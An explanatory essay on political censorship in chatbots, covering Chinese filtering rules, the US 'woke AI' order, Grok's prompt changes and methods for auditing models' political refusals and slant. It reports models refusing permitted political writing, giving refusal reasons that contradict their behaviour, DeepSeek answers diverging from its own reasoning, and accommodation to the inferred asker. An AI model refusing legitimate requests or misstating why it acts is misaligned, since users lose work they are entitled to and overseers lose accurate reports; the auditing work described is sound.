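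Every stage combines several technologies. Developers filter training data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks, and must update the keyword list at least once a week. The standard describes classifiers as covering all 31 risks, which is the clearest evidence among these cases that a government expects safety classifiers to detect political offences. Qwen3Guard's political category has a narrower written definition, but Alibaba developed it in a country where the law already treated political content as a safety problem.

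Companies don't always learn why they fail government audits. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Language Log, that officials came to the company's office to audit it. The company failed the first time, and the reason "wasn't very clear", so it consulted its competitors, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after months. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to block more than the law requires.

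How strictly the authorities enforce the newer standard is less certain. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, doubts that companies rushing to release models will follow all of it. It also observes that China's standards body has become less open and often publishes standards late. The body issued this one in April 2025 but didn't post it online until the end of June.

The government's best argument is that the rules also deal with harms almost everyone recognises. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that outside researchers found Chinese chatbots safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower risk of steering people towards self-harm. This finding supports the parts of the list about violence and self-harm, but it is no reason to stop a chatbot from discussing civil liberties in Hong Kong.

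### Answers that disappear

The rules visibly affect the products. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in English and got a detailed, 662-word answer. Seconds later, the chatbot deleted it and displayed "Let's talk about something else."

For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers so they could compare what the servers sent with what a user would see.

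Researchers found that chatbots could be blocked at three points: when the question arrived, around the web search, and while or after the answer was written. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Alibaba's Qwen correctly answered Xi Jinping, but the website then replaced the answer with a warning that the text might contain "inappropriate content". Baidu's chatbot sometimes sent the whole answer to the browser but displayed only a word or two.

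The services blocked questions very consistently but blocked answers erratically. In four of the services, a question that triggered a block did so in all five tests. In 349 cases a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them. This is probably because a chatbot words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain whatever triggers the filter. A user who gets an answer one day and a warning the next may reasonably suspect a technical fault.

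The companies also differed widely. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14. The researchers counted only blocks by outside filters, and a model can also learn to refuse or to give the official view, so the low count doesn't show that Doubao is the freest of the five. The difference suggests that companies choose quite different ways to obey the same law. Experts on Chinese censorship chose the questions to trigger blocks, so the study can't show how often ordinary users meet one.

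Outsiders usually can't tell whether a word list or a classifier blocked a question. Ablove and colleagues describe the methods as traditional and dated, and a word list would produce blocks that never vary. The filters seem to be separate from the models. Woo mentions American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers and found that much of the censorship disappeared. Qwen's software also attached topic labels to the questions it let through, such as "Politics", "Censorship" and occasionally "Core Socialist Values". The study doesn't establish what Alibaba used these labels for.

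### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government has tried to influence what models say by choosing which ones to buy, though it has no comparable list of forbidden subjects. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

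The government's case begins with real failures. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. An official who needs an accurate picture or summary shouldn't have to correct for a model developer's politics. The government is also acting as a customer, and a company that dislikes its conditions can sell to other customers, since the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A ban on hidden partisan instructions would be reasonable in almost any public contract.

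In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including the acceptable use policy and information about the model. Suppliers must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can generally judge compliance from such documents without demanding the model's weights. These requirements are much milder than a Chinese audit, and they could make models more open, since the order lets a company show compliance by disclosing its system prompt.

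Critics object that the order itself isn't neutral, because it names only one ideology, which is associated with the president's opponents. Ball and Hackemann treat the administration's demands as political pressure on companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that the policy could push developers to abandon work that makes models less biased and more accurate. If a company doesn't keep a separate model for the government, a change it makes to win a federal contract may also affect its other users.

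The wording supports some of this criticism. A general rule against partisan slant would have covered diversity policies without naming them, and naming them shows suppliers which kind of slant is most likely to lose them a contract. A developer might delete a rule against demeaning transgender people from its harm taxonomy in response, without being ordered to. The strength of the criticism depends largely on whether agencies would treat a model slanted towards the president's views as an equally serious breach.

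The law is also less clear here than it would be for a direct order to censor. American courts give the government wide freedom to choose what it pays for, but they have limited its power to use funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded work. The government could probably defend conditions on the model an agency uses more easily than pressure to change the public version.

### Grok and its owner

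Sometimes a company's owner changes how its chatbot answers political questions. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on his social network, X. Ball and Hackemann report that Musk announced he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects including left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that Grok's tone soon changed. They attribute the shifts mainly to changes in its system prompt.

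In one of the best-known episodes, in May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even in replies to unrelated questions. Ball and Hackemann regard this as a deliberate change to promote Musk's agenda. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that broke its policies, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but in both, someone with access changed what a widely used chatbot said about a political subject without retraining it.

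In July, after xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, the chatbot posted antisemitic content and praised Hitler. Nobody has shown that xAI wanted that result, and the company apologised. A word list blocks only the words on it, but a language model has to interpret its instructions, so a short phrase about political correctness can affect its answers on subjects the author never considered.

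A company can slant a chatbot by tightening its rules for one side's claims or by relaxing them for the other's. Grok's July instruction loosened a restriction, and some users had wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions, but the owner still decided which views should appear more freely in its answers.

### Coercion, openness and appeal

A Grok user who dislikes Musk's choices can easily switch to another chatbot. An American supplier can turn down a federal contract, though it may lose a lot of money. A warehouse worker can talk to colleagues outside the company's app but may fear losing their job. Developers in China have the least choice, because they can't lawfully offer a public chatbot on other terms, and the 2023 measures let the authorities block foreign services that don't comply. According to the report quoted by Language Log, companies in China must also cut off users who ask improper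 questions three times in a row or five times in a day.

The cases rank differently on openness. China publishes its categories and pass marks, whereas the public learned of Amazon's list and Facebook's example only because insiders talked to journalists. But the Chinese categories are so broad that publishing them helps users very little, and the keywords used to decide individual cases stay secret. Qwen displayed a warning when it removed an answer, but when DeepSeek blocked a question, Ablove and colleagues could tell the on-screen message from an ordinary refusal only by examining the network traffic. xAI's published prompts are more useful because anyone can compare versions, provided xAI publishes all of them promptly.

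Appeals are weak almost everywhere. Chinese companies must accept complaints and respond within a stated time, and users have a right to report a service that breaks the rules. That right mostly helps people who want more content removed. The standard requires models to answer any question that isn't obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content, so a user could argue that a refusal broke it, but the measures create no specific right to challenge a refusal. An American supplier that loses a contract can go to court. An American worker can file a charge with the Labor Board, which is a real remedy but a slow one that may come too late to help a union drive that depended on the blocked messages.

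## Testing a model for political suppression

Users can't see a chatbot's filters or hidden instructions, but they can compare its answers without the developer's help. If it writes a flyer against Chile's transport minister but refuses to write one against Thailand's, that is evidence of unequal treatment. One pair of answers doesn't prove much, because the chatbot might comply if asked again, or it might have refused for a reason unrelated to politics. A good test has to rule out both possibilities.

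### Writing matched requests

The tester writes requests in pairs that differ in only one respect.

| What changes | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Country | "Make a flyer criticising Chile's transport minister" | "Make a flyer criticising Thailand's transport minister" |
| Viewpoint | "Write a post supporting the bus strike" | "Write a post opposing the bus strike" |
| Action | "Write a post criticising the minister" | "Invite people to a peaceful protest against the minister" |
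| Politics | "Make a flyer criticising the transport minister" | "Make a flyer criticising the football team's manager" |

The request for a flyer attacking the football manager is a control. If the chatbot refuses it too, it may just be cautious about attacking anyone. The control should be about as harsh as the political request, because a milder one would make an ordinary reluctance to insult people look like political bias.

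In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues made most of these comparisons on ten models. They set identical requests in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution can't explain the difference, because only the setting changed. These models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the event was peaceful and supported the government.

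However, when Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models as groups, the difference in political refusals depended on which models they included. Testing pairs on a single model therefore gives better evidence than ranking countries by how often their models refuse.

Pairs that differ in viewpoint need a different kind of grading, because a chatbot may write both posts but put more effort into one. *Clash of Languages* (2026) graded 12,318 pairs of answers to requests to argue for and against a position on whether each model treated the two sides alike. The researchers also identified 790 refusals by hand and repeated part of the analysis without them, because a refusal contains no argument to measure.

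### Running the test

With the pairs written, the tester can proceed as follows.

1. Send each request several times, on several different days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's scores differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. Five runs in one afternoon can make a chatbot look steadier than it is.
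2. Repeat the test in other languages and from other countries, changing one of these at a time. Native speakers should check the translations.
3. Vary who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) warns that a single prompt mixes a model's own leaning with its accommodation to the kind of person it infers is asking. Adding "I drive a bus" or "I manage a bus company" to both halves of a pair helps to separate the two.
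4. Sort the results into full answers, evasions, open refusals, admissions of ignorance and technical failures. Some of the refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) were from models that didn't recognise the politician's name, which could make an obscure minister look protected.
5. Have two people grade a sample without seeing each other's verdicts, and check any automatic grader against them. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), AI judges detect political framing two to three times as often as people do.
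6. Save the model version, the date, any system prompt and every answer, then run the test again after each update.

The last step is difficult because companies withdraw old models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared releases of Grok, but Grok 3 is no longer available to retest. The study also illustrates why refusals need their own category. When it scored them as neutral answers, the change between Grok releases disappeared from the average.

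### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) reports a test of this kind on ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no role in the research.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it used four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. It sent seven kinds of request about each target, five times each, in English and from an Australian internet address. This produced 13,524 usable answers.

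| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justifying or satirising violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the gap for flyers and poems was statistically significant. The study lacked a non-political control. The requests about violence come closest to one, but the models refused nearly all of them, so refusal rates could differ little between countries.

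Refusal rates varied widely between the models behind these averages. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of the flyers and poems about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%, and GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. With a different selection of ten models, the Board could have found a much larger or smaller gap.

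Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It protects speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the flyers and poems about Taiwan, against 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwanese law can't account for this, so the models may have learned to treat Taiwan itself as a sensitive subject. (The Board's table of Taiwan results probably has some model names swapped. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25%, although the text reports no refusals of such requests by that model.)

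The reasons models gave often didn't match their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write four of five flyers against Turkey's president, once explaining that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which didn't bind a user in Australia. The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused, and it wants companies to give users accurate ones.

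The main finding depends on two prompts, one for a flyer and one for a limerick, and other wordings might have produced a different gap. The study also can't tell whether the gap comes from training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or some combination of them. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and protesters face more danger in Thailand than in Chile. A model trained to avoid putting people at risk could therefore produce much of the gap without any government pressuring its developer. Danger to protesters there would still be a poor reason to refuse someone in Brisbane, but fixing that would require a different remedy than fixing the effects of government pressure.

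The Board tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots that most people use. It turned off the cloud companies' optional safety filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, so the chatbots may well refuse more requests.

### How certain is a gap of 20 points?

Suppose a tester sends 200 requests about each group of countries and gets 28 refusals for the permissive group (14%) and 68 for the restrictive group (34%). The gap is 20 percentage points. If all the answers are independent of one another, its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one test to the next, is:

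√(0.14 × 0.86 / 200 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 200) = 0.042

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 12 to 28 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large.

But repeated prompts aren't independent. If the 200 requests are really 40 different requests sent five times each, and the chatbot always treats the same request the same way, the four extra runs add nothing and the tester effectively has 40 answers. Most chatbots are somewhere between perfectly consistent and completely random. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which repetition increases the variance:

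design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per request, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different requests) to 1 (identical). If m is 5 and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 4.2. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 4.2, which raises it to about 0.085, and the interval widens to between 3 and 37 points. The gap is probably still real, but it could be trivial or very large.

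Requests about the same country also resemble one another. If a model has learned to avoid criticising the Thai monarchy, dozens of requests about the king mostly measure that one tendency. The Board had only five countries in each group, and a claim about restrictive countries in general needs more.

The Board sent about 2,000 flyer and poem requests per group. If all of them were independent, the interval would be only about 17 to 23 points. The Board instead used a statistical model that allows for similarities among results from the same AI model, place or type of target. It estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.63 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.10.

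The figure of 8.63 estimates the change in the odds of refusal for a given model and target. It doesn't mean that refusals were 8.63 times as common. The odds calculated from the raw percentages, which average models that never refuse with models that often do, are only about 3.2 times as high.

A tester who can run more requests should therefore write new ones and add countries before adding repeats. Some repetition is still necessary, because a tester can't tell from one answer whether the model refuses a request consistently or only occasionally.

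### Repeating the test every two weeks

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time and publishes the results on a website. It covers 421 topics, of which 401 come from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 are sensitive in China. Every two weeks, the software asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics and counts how often they openly refuse. The text never changes, so a change in the refusal rate must come from the model, its filters or chance.

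Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 2.6%, but it refused 31% of the pages on the Chinese sensitive topics, a difference that the overall rate alone would not show.

The system also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion went from zero to 20%, though that figure represents just two pages.

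When GPT-4.1 also began refusing more pages about abortion, Dai and colleagues ran some of them 100 times each to check whether this was due to chance. GPT-4.1 openly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, evading the request in the other 12 runs. It never refused the control page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular test had recorded no refusal for that page, which shows that a single run can miss a page the model usually refuses.

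The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain because they had no set of 100 runs from before it. Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but only the timing connects the bill to the model's behaviour.

GPT-4.1's stated reasons for refusing were no more reliable than those in the Board's test. It refused to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing the article's length, but it had repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases in the data.

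Software that recognises refusals by their wording can also go out of date. GPT-5 phrased its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that the researchers needed an almost entirely new list of phrases. If they had kept the old list, they might have reported that refusals had nearly vanished.

One full run cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5, so most researchers can't afford to repeat every page 100 times. A cheaper plan is to run everything once, then repeat the pages whose results changed and a few whose results didn't. Running the same small set of pages many times in every test would also provide the missing baseline figures.

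### Changing the language and the location

The largest of these studies, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, appeared at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. They used VPNs to reach the online models from 12 countries. They counted outright refusals as "hard moderation", and evasions, heavy disclaimers and misinformation as "soft moderation".

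| Category | Replies with hard or soft moderation |
|---|---|
| Generally unsafe, such as bomb-making | 70.0% |
| Hate speech | 52.8% |
| Sexuality | 42.5% |
| Politics | 17.1% |
| Religion | 13.3% |

The models moderated politics much less than hate speech, which is evidence against the idea that political speech is their main target. But the table doesn't compare political and non-political requests of equal severity. A question about building a bomb gives a model far more reason to refuse than a complaint about a vice-premier does. The average also hides differences between models. DeepSeek's online service moderated 47.2% of its replies to the statements chosen for China, compared with 20.4% for the other online models.

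"Soft moderation" is also a very broad category. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden to society, Gemini disagreed and explained why, and Lipphardt and colleagues counted the reply as moderated. But Gemini hadn't withheld any information, and disagreeing with a user is different from refusing to help. Their classifier found soft moderation in 53.9% of replies, while Gemini and ChatGPT, acting as judges, each found it in about 16%. Much of that difference probably comes from disagreement over what the term should cover. A political test that counted every disagreement as suppression would penalise a chatbot for correcting a false claim about an election.

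Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of its replies to German political statements when the researchers connected from India, compared with about 35% for the same statements from Germany and 29% from Brazil. Moderation also varied by language, affecting 33.8% of replies to Zulu prompts and 22.4% of replies to Portuguese ones. The researchers suspect that models were trained on too little Zulu to judge it well and therefore respond cautiously. If they are right, the higher rate would be a serious problem for Zulu speakers but not evidence of political censorship.

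They ran each query only once because of the cost. Chance has little effect on the averages, which come from many replies, but it could explain part of a difference between two countries on one set of statements.

Comparing an online service with a downloaded copy of the same model can help show whether a restriction comes from outside the model. For DeepSeek, the difference is small, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The results section reports soft moderation of 26.8% online and 23.2% offline, but the abstract gives the opposite order.

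### Censorship or a safety refusal?

A chatbot may refuse a political request for an ordinary safety reason. In the AI Watchman data, OpenAI's moderation service flagged a page about Joe Biden's family because it described a fatal car accident. On a chart of refusals by topic, that flag looks like sensitivity about a president.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish safety refusals from political censorship by asking about each subject in two ways. They built 3,600 political prompts from censored tweets and from questions that are sensitive in China, such as how to undermine the "One China" principle to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. The second version only asks whether the model can answer questions about the topic, such as Taiwan's diplomacy. If a model refuses only the first version, the aggressive wording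 may be the cause, but if it refuses both, the topic itself is a more likely cause.

They then calculated how much of the refusal rate disappeared:

S = 1 − Rc / Rr

Rr is the refusal rate for the explicit requests, and Rc is the rate for the neutral questions.

| Model | Explicit request | Neutral question | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0.81 |
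| DeepSeek R1 (version based on Llama) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0.54 |

Of the three models, DeepSeek's refused the fewest explicit requests but refused more neutral questions than either of the others. A test that used only explicit requests would have ranked it the most open.

Yadav and colleagues go too far in treating every refusal of a neutral question as a form of censorship. A cautious model could refuse a question about a terrorist group's tactics because of the topic, however politely the question is worded. In other respects the test is too lenient. A model passes if it replies that it can answer questions about Taiwan, and the test doesn't check whether its answers are good. The formula also leaves out partial refusals, which made up 19.9% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses to the neutral questions.

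The researchers also tried erasing the concept of politics from the internal states of two small models. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 15% of the explicit prompts, down from 63%, which suggests that it had refused many of them because of their political content. But the same edit completely broke the guard model Llama Guard 3, so part of the drop may be due to damage to the model rather than the loss of the concept.

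Combining the neutral question with the change of country used by Liu and colleagues would give stronger evidence than either method alone. If a chatbot refuses to help with a peaceful march in Beijing, helps with the same march in a fictional city, and won't answer a neutral question about marches in China, safety is a poor explanation. If it refuses to help with marches anywhere, it may just be overcautious. Neither result shows whether somebody ordered the restriction, because a chatbot that learned it from censored training data could give the same answers.

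### Slanted answers

These tests produce very different refusal rates, mainly because they ask for different things.

| Test | Political request | Refused or moderated | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Flyer or poem against a leader | 14% and 34% | Effects of the user's language and location |
| Dai and colleagues | Repeat a Wikipedia page | 1.2% to 3.9% | Refusals to argue or organise; evasions |
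| Lipphardt and colleagues | Reply to a sensitive statement | 17.1% | Whether a particular reply was typical |
| Yadav and colleagues | Explicit request on a censored subject | 20% to 63% | Whether a willing model answers honestly |

A more serious weakness is that a refusal rate doesn't measure what a model says when it does answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 sensitive topics to DeepSeek, which openly blocked only 12, or about 2%. But its answers often differed from the reasoning it had written beforehand, especially when prompts mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that could mobilise people. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes models that never refused but gave the most heavily steered answers, and so would pass any test that only counts refusals.

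In the Board's own results, for example, the models refused to give opinions about permissive and restrictive countries equally often, but they were more likely to advise supporting permissive governments and more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The advice against protesting isn't necessarily praise for restrictive governments, since 57% of those responses mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Risk less easily explains DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China, because all 60 favoured the authorities.

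Slant can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* whose researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. Neither answer is a refusal. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

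Some slant is easier to catch because it includes false statements. Alibaba's Qwen 3, for example, answered a question about the persecution of Uyghurs with the claim that China had never set up re-education camps. Lipphardt and colleagues counted this as misinformation. An answer that contains only true statements can be just as one-sided if it leaves out inconvenient facts, and fact-checking won't reveal the omission.

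Testers can measure slant by grading pairs of answers for even-handedness, meaning equal treatment of both sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports even-handedness scores and refusal rates for several models.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
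| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

A tester needs to measure both how often a model refuses and how even-handed it is. Gemini refused eight times as often as GPT-5.5 but was about equally even-handed. DeepSeek refused at almost the same rate as Gemini but was clearly less even-handed.

In a simple version of this test, a tester could ask a chatbot for the best case for a bus strike and the best case against it. Before reading the answers, the tester should list the facts and arguments that a good answer on each side would contain. The tester can then count how many of these appear in each answer, and how many unrequested warnings or counterarguments the chatbot adds. Supporters and opponents of the strike should both grade the answers, because each group is likely to notice different omissions.

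Even this comparison won't catch a bias that affects both answers equally. If a developer removed every account of successful bus strikes from the training data, the case for the strike would be weaker, but the case against it might be weaker too, because it would have no examples of success to rebut. The two answers could then look balanced. To notice what was missing, the tester would need a source outside the model, such as a newspaper archive or the union's records.

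## Deciding who may set and change the labels

A tester who shows that a chatbot argues badly for a bus strike can publish the result, but at present usually only the company that developed the model or the one that deploys it can change the labels. Neither company has an obvious right to decide what counts as toxic for everyone else, and several others have reasonable claims to that authority.

### Who has a claim

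| Candidate | Source of legitimacy | What it knows | What could capture it | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Built the model and answers for its harms | How the model behaves across many uses | Profit, its owner's politics, government pressure | Users can complain, but the company decides |
| Deploying company | Runs the service | Its own product and customers | Managers who dislike criticism | Customers can leave; workers may have labour law |
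| Individual user | Reads the answers | Their own purpose and tolerance | Very little, though they may want to harm others | Users can change their own settings |
| Affected communities | Suffer the abuse and the wrongful removals | Slang, reclaimed slurs, coded insults | Self-appointed spokespeople | Members, if the group has a process |
| Standards body | Shared rules from a documented process | How different companies' systems compare | The companies that staff and fund it | Outsiders can comment, usually without a right to an answer |
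| Elected government | Votes | Local law and local harms | Politicians who want less criticism | Citizens, through courts and elections |
| Human-rights law | Treaties that protect minorities as well as majorities | General principles, but no slang | States that interpret it to suit themselves | Individuals, slowly, and mostly against states |

A developer sees complaints and test results from far more conversations than anyone else, so it is often the first to learn that a definition is failing. But it also has its own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how the company's models should behave, includes protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Any company would want that, but a legitimate poem mocking a head of state could cause both kinds of harm. A developer can also decide on its own to stop testing for a risk. Fortune (2025) reported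 that OpenAI had decided to stop assessing new models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people or help to swing elections, and to rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead.

The deploying company knows its own service better than the developer does. A company that runs a homework helper for children has good reason to block swearing that a novelist's writing tool should allow. A company's claim to set the labels is weaker when they apply to people who can't easily leave, such as its employees.

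Users have the best claim to decide what they themselves read. OpenAI partly accepts this, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user who asks to be "roasted" can generally override the default rule against abuse. Users have a much weaker claim to decide what the chatbot may help them send to someone else.

Affected communities know things a developer is unlikely to work out alone, but they disagree among themselves. A rule about strike talk affects drivers who want to strike and drivers who don't, and whichever group the developer consults gains power over the other. A standards body can spread the decision among several organisations, but MLCommons, whose process is fairly open, still produced an election rule that fails correct answers if they lack a disclaimer.

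Governments have been working out how to change rules for much longer than AI companies have. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the American procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments and must respond to significant objections before finalising the rule. In practice, organisations that comment repeatedly dominate because they can afford the technical work. A union branch commenting on a definition of harassment would probably face companies with full-time lawyers. Politicians also have a personal stake in any definition of abuse that covers insults to them.

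Of the candidates, only human-rights law is designed to protect unpopular speakers from a majority. It binds states, but the Oversight Board also relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what companies should do. Under Principle 23, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when other demands conflict with them. Principle 19 covers harm linked to a company through its business relationships, so a developer has some responsibility for what its customers' products suppress. Neither the law nor the principles help a labeller decide whether a particular nickname for refugees is an insult.

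These decisions should probably be divided. Human-rights law can set the outer limits, and legislatures can define what is unlawful within them. A developer, ideally following a shared standard, can keep a short general list of harms and check it with the communities it affects. The deploying company can then decide what is off-topic, and users can decide how much rudeness they want to see. OpenAI's "chain of command" partly follows this model. It has a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults that deploying companies and users can change, though OpenAI decides which rules belong in which set.

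### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how a model behaves. In the 2023 experiment behind the paper, about 1,000 American adults voted on rules for a chatbot or added their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed at least as well as the one trained on the company's own principles, and argues that the public can debate written principles much more easily than the scattered choices of paid labellers.

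OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later attempt that contributed to the rules for products already in use. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

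Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the written rules, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which could partly explain the agreement.

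OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, while a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for adults.

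The refusal is defensible, because someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million personalised messages. But the exercise was closer to a consultation than a vote. The political change OpenAI adopted clarified its existing rules, and the company acknowledges that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher up its hierarchy. It also didn't ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

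Automation can also make the process harder to justify. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that nobody can justify a computation to the people it affects unless someone can replicate it in practice. OpenAI concedes that an update process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, and that its automated proposals can change with the underlying model. It did release the participants' responses, so outsiders can at least try interpreting them in other ways.

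Another idea is to give each person an AI agent that argues for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

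Agents might suit a company that changes its definitions too often for people to attend every discussion. But in 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the outcome if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, if it spoke later, or if it ran on a particular model. An organised group that knew this could shift a definition of harassment without having better arguments. Fixing the message length and using the same model for everyone would remove some of the advantage.

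### Ten requirements for a shared tool

Even a well-chosen definition can drift once a company starts using it. Hartmann and colleagues draw on the failures of Perspective to derive ten requirements for any replacement, which they sort into five groups by the failure each addresses.

| Failure | Requirements | What the tool's maintainers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repeat a result | Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric, and keep fixed versions that people can cite |
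| Nobody knows what a score means | Validity, contextuality | State what the tool measures and where it stops working; take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation |
| The score hides disagreement | Uncertainty, legitimacy | Base scores on how far people agree; define toxicity with affected communities and record their disagreements |
| Errors go unnoticed or unexplained | Multilinguality, transparency, accountability | Report accuracy for each language; open the weights, data and labelling rules to auditors; publish what audits find and what changed |
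| One company controls the tool | Independence, sustainability | Keep the tool open-source and separate from the models it grades; spread the funding |

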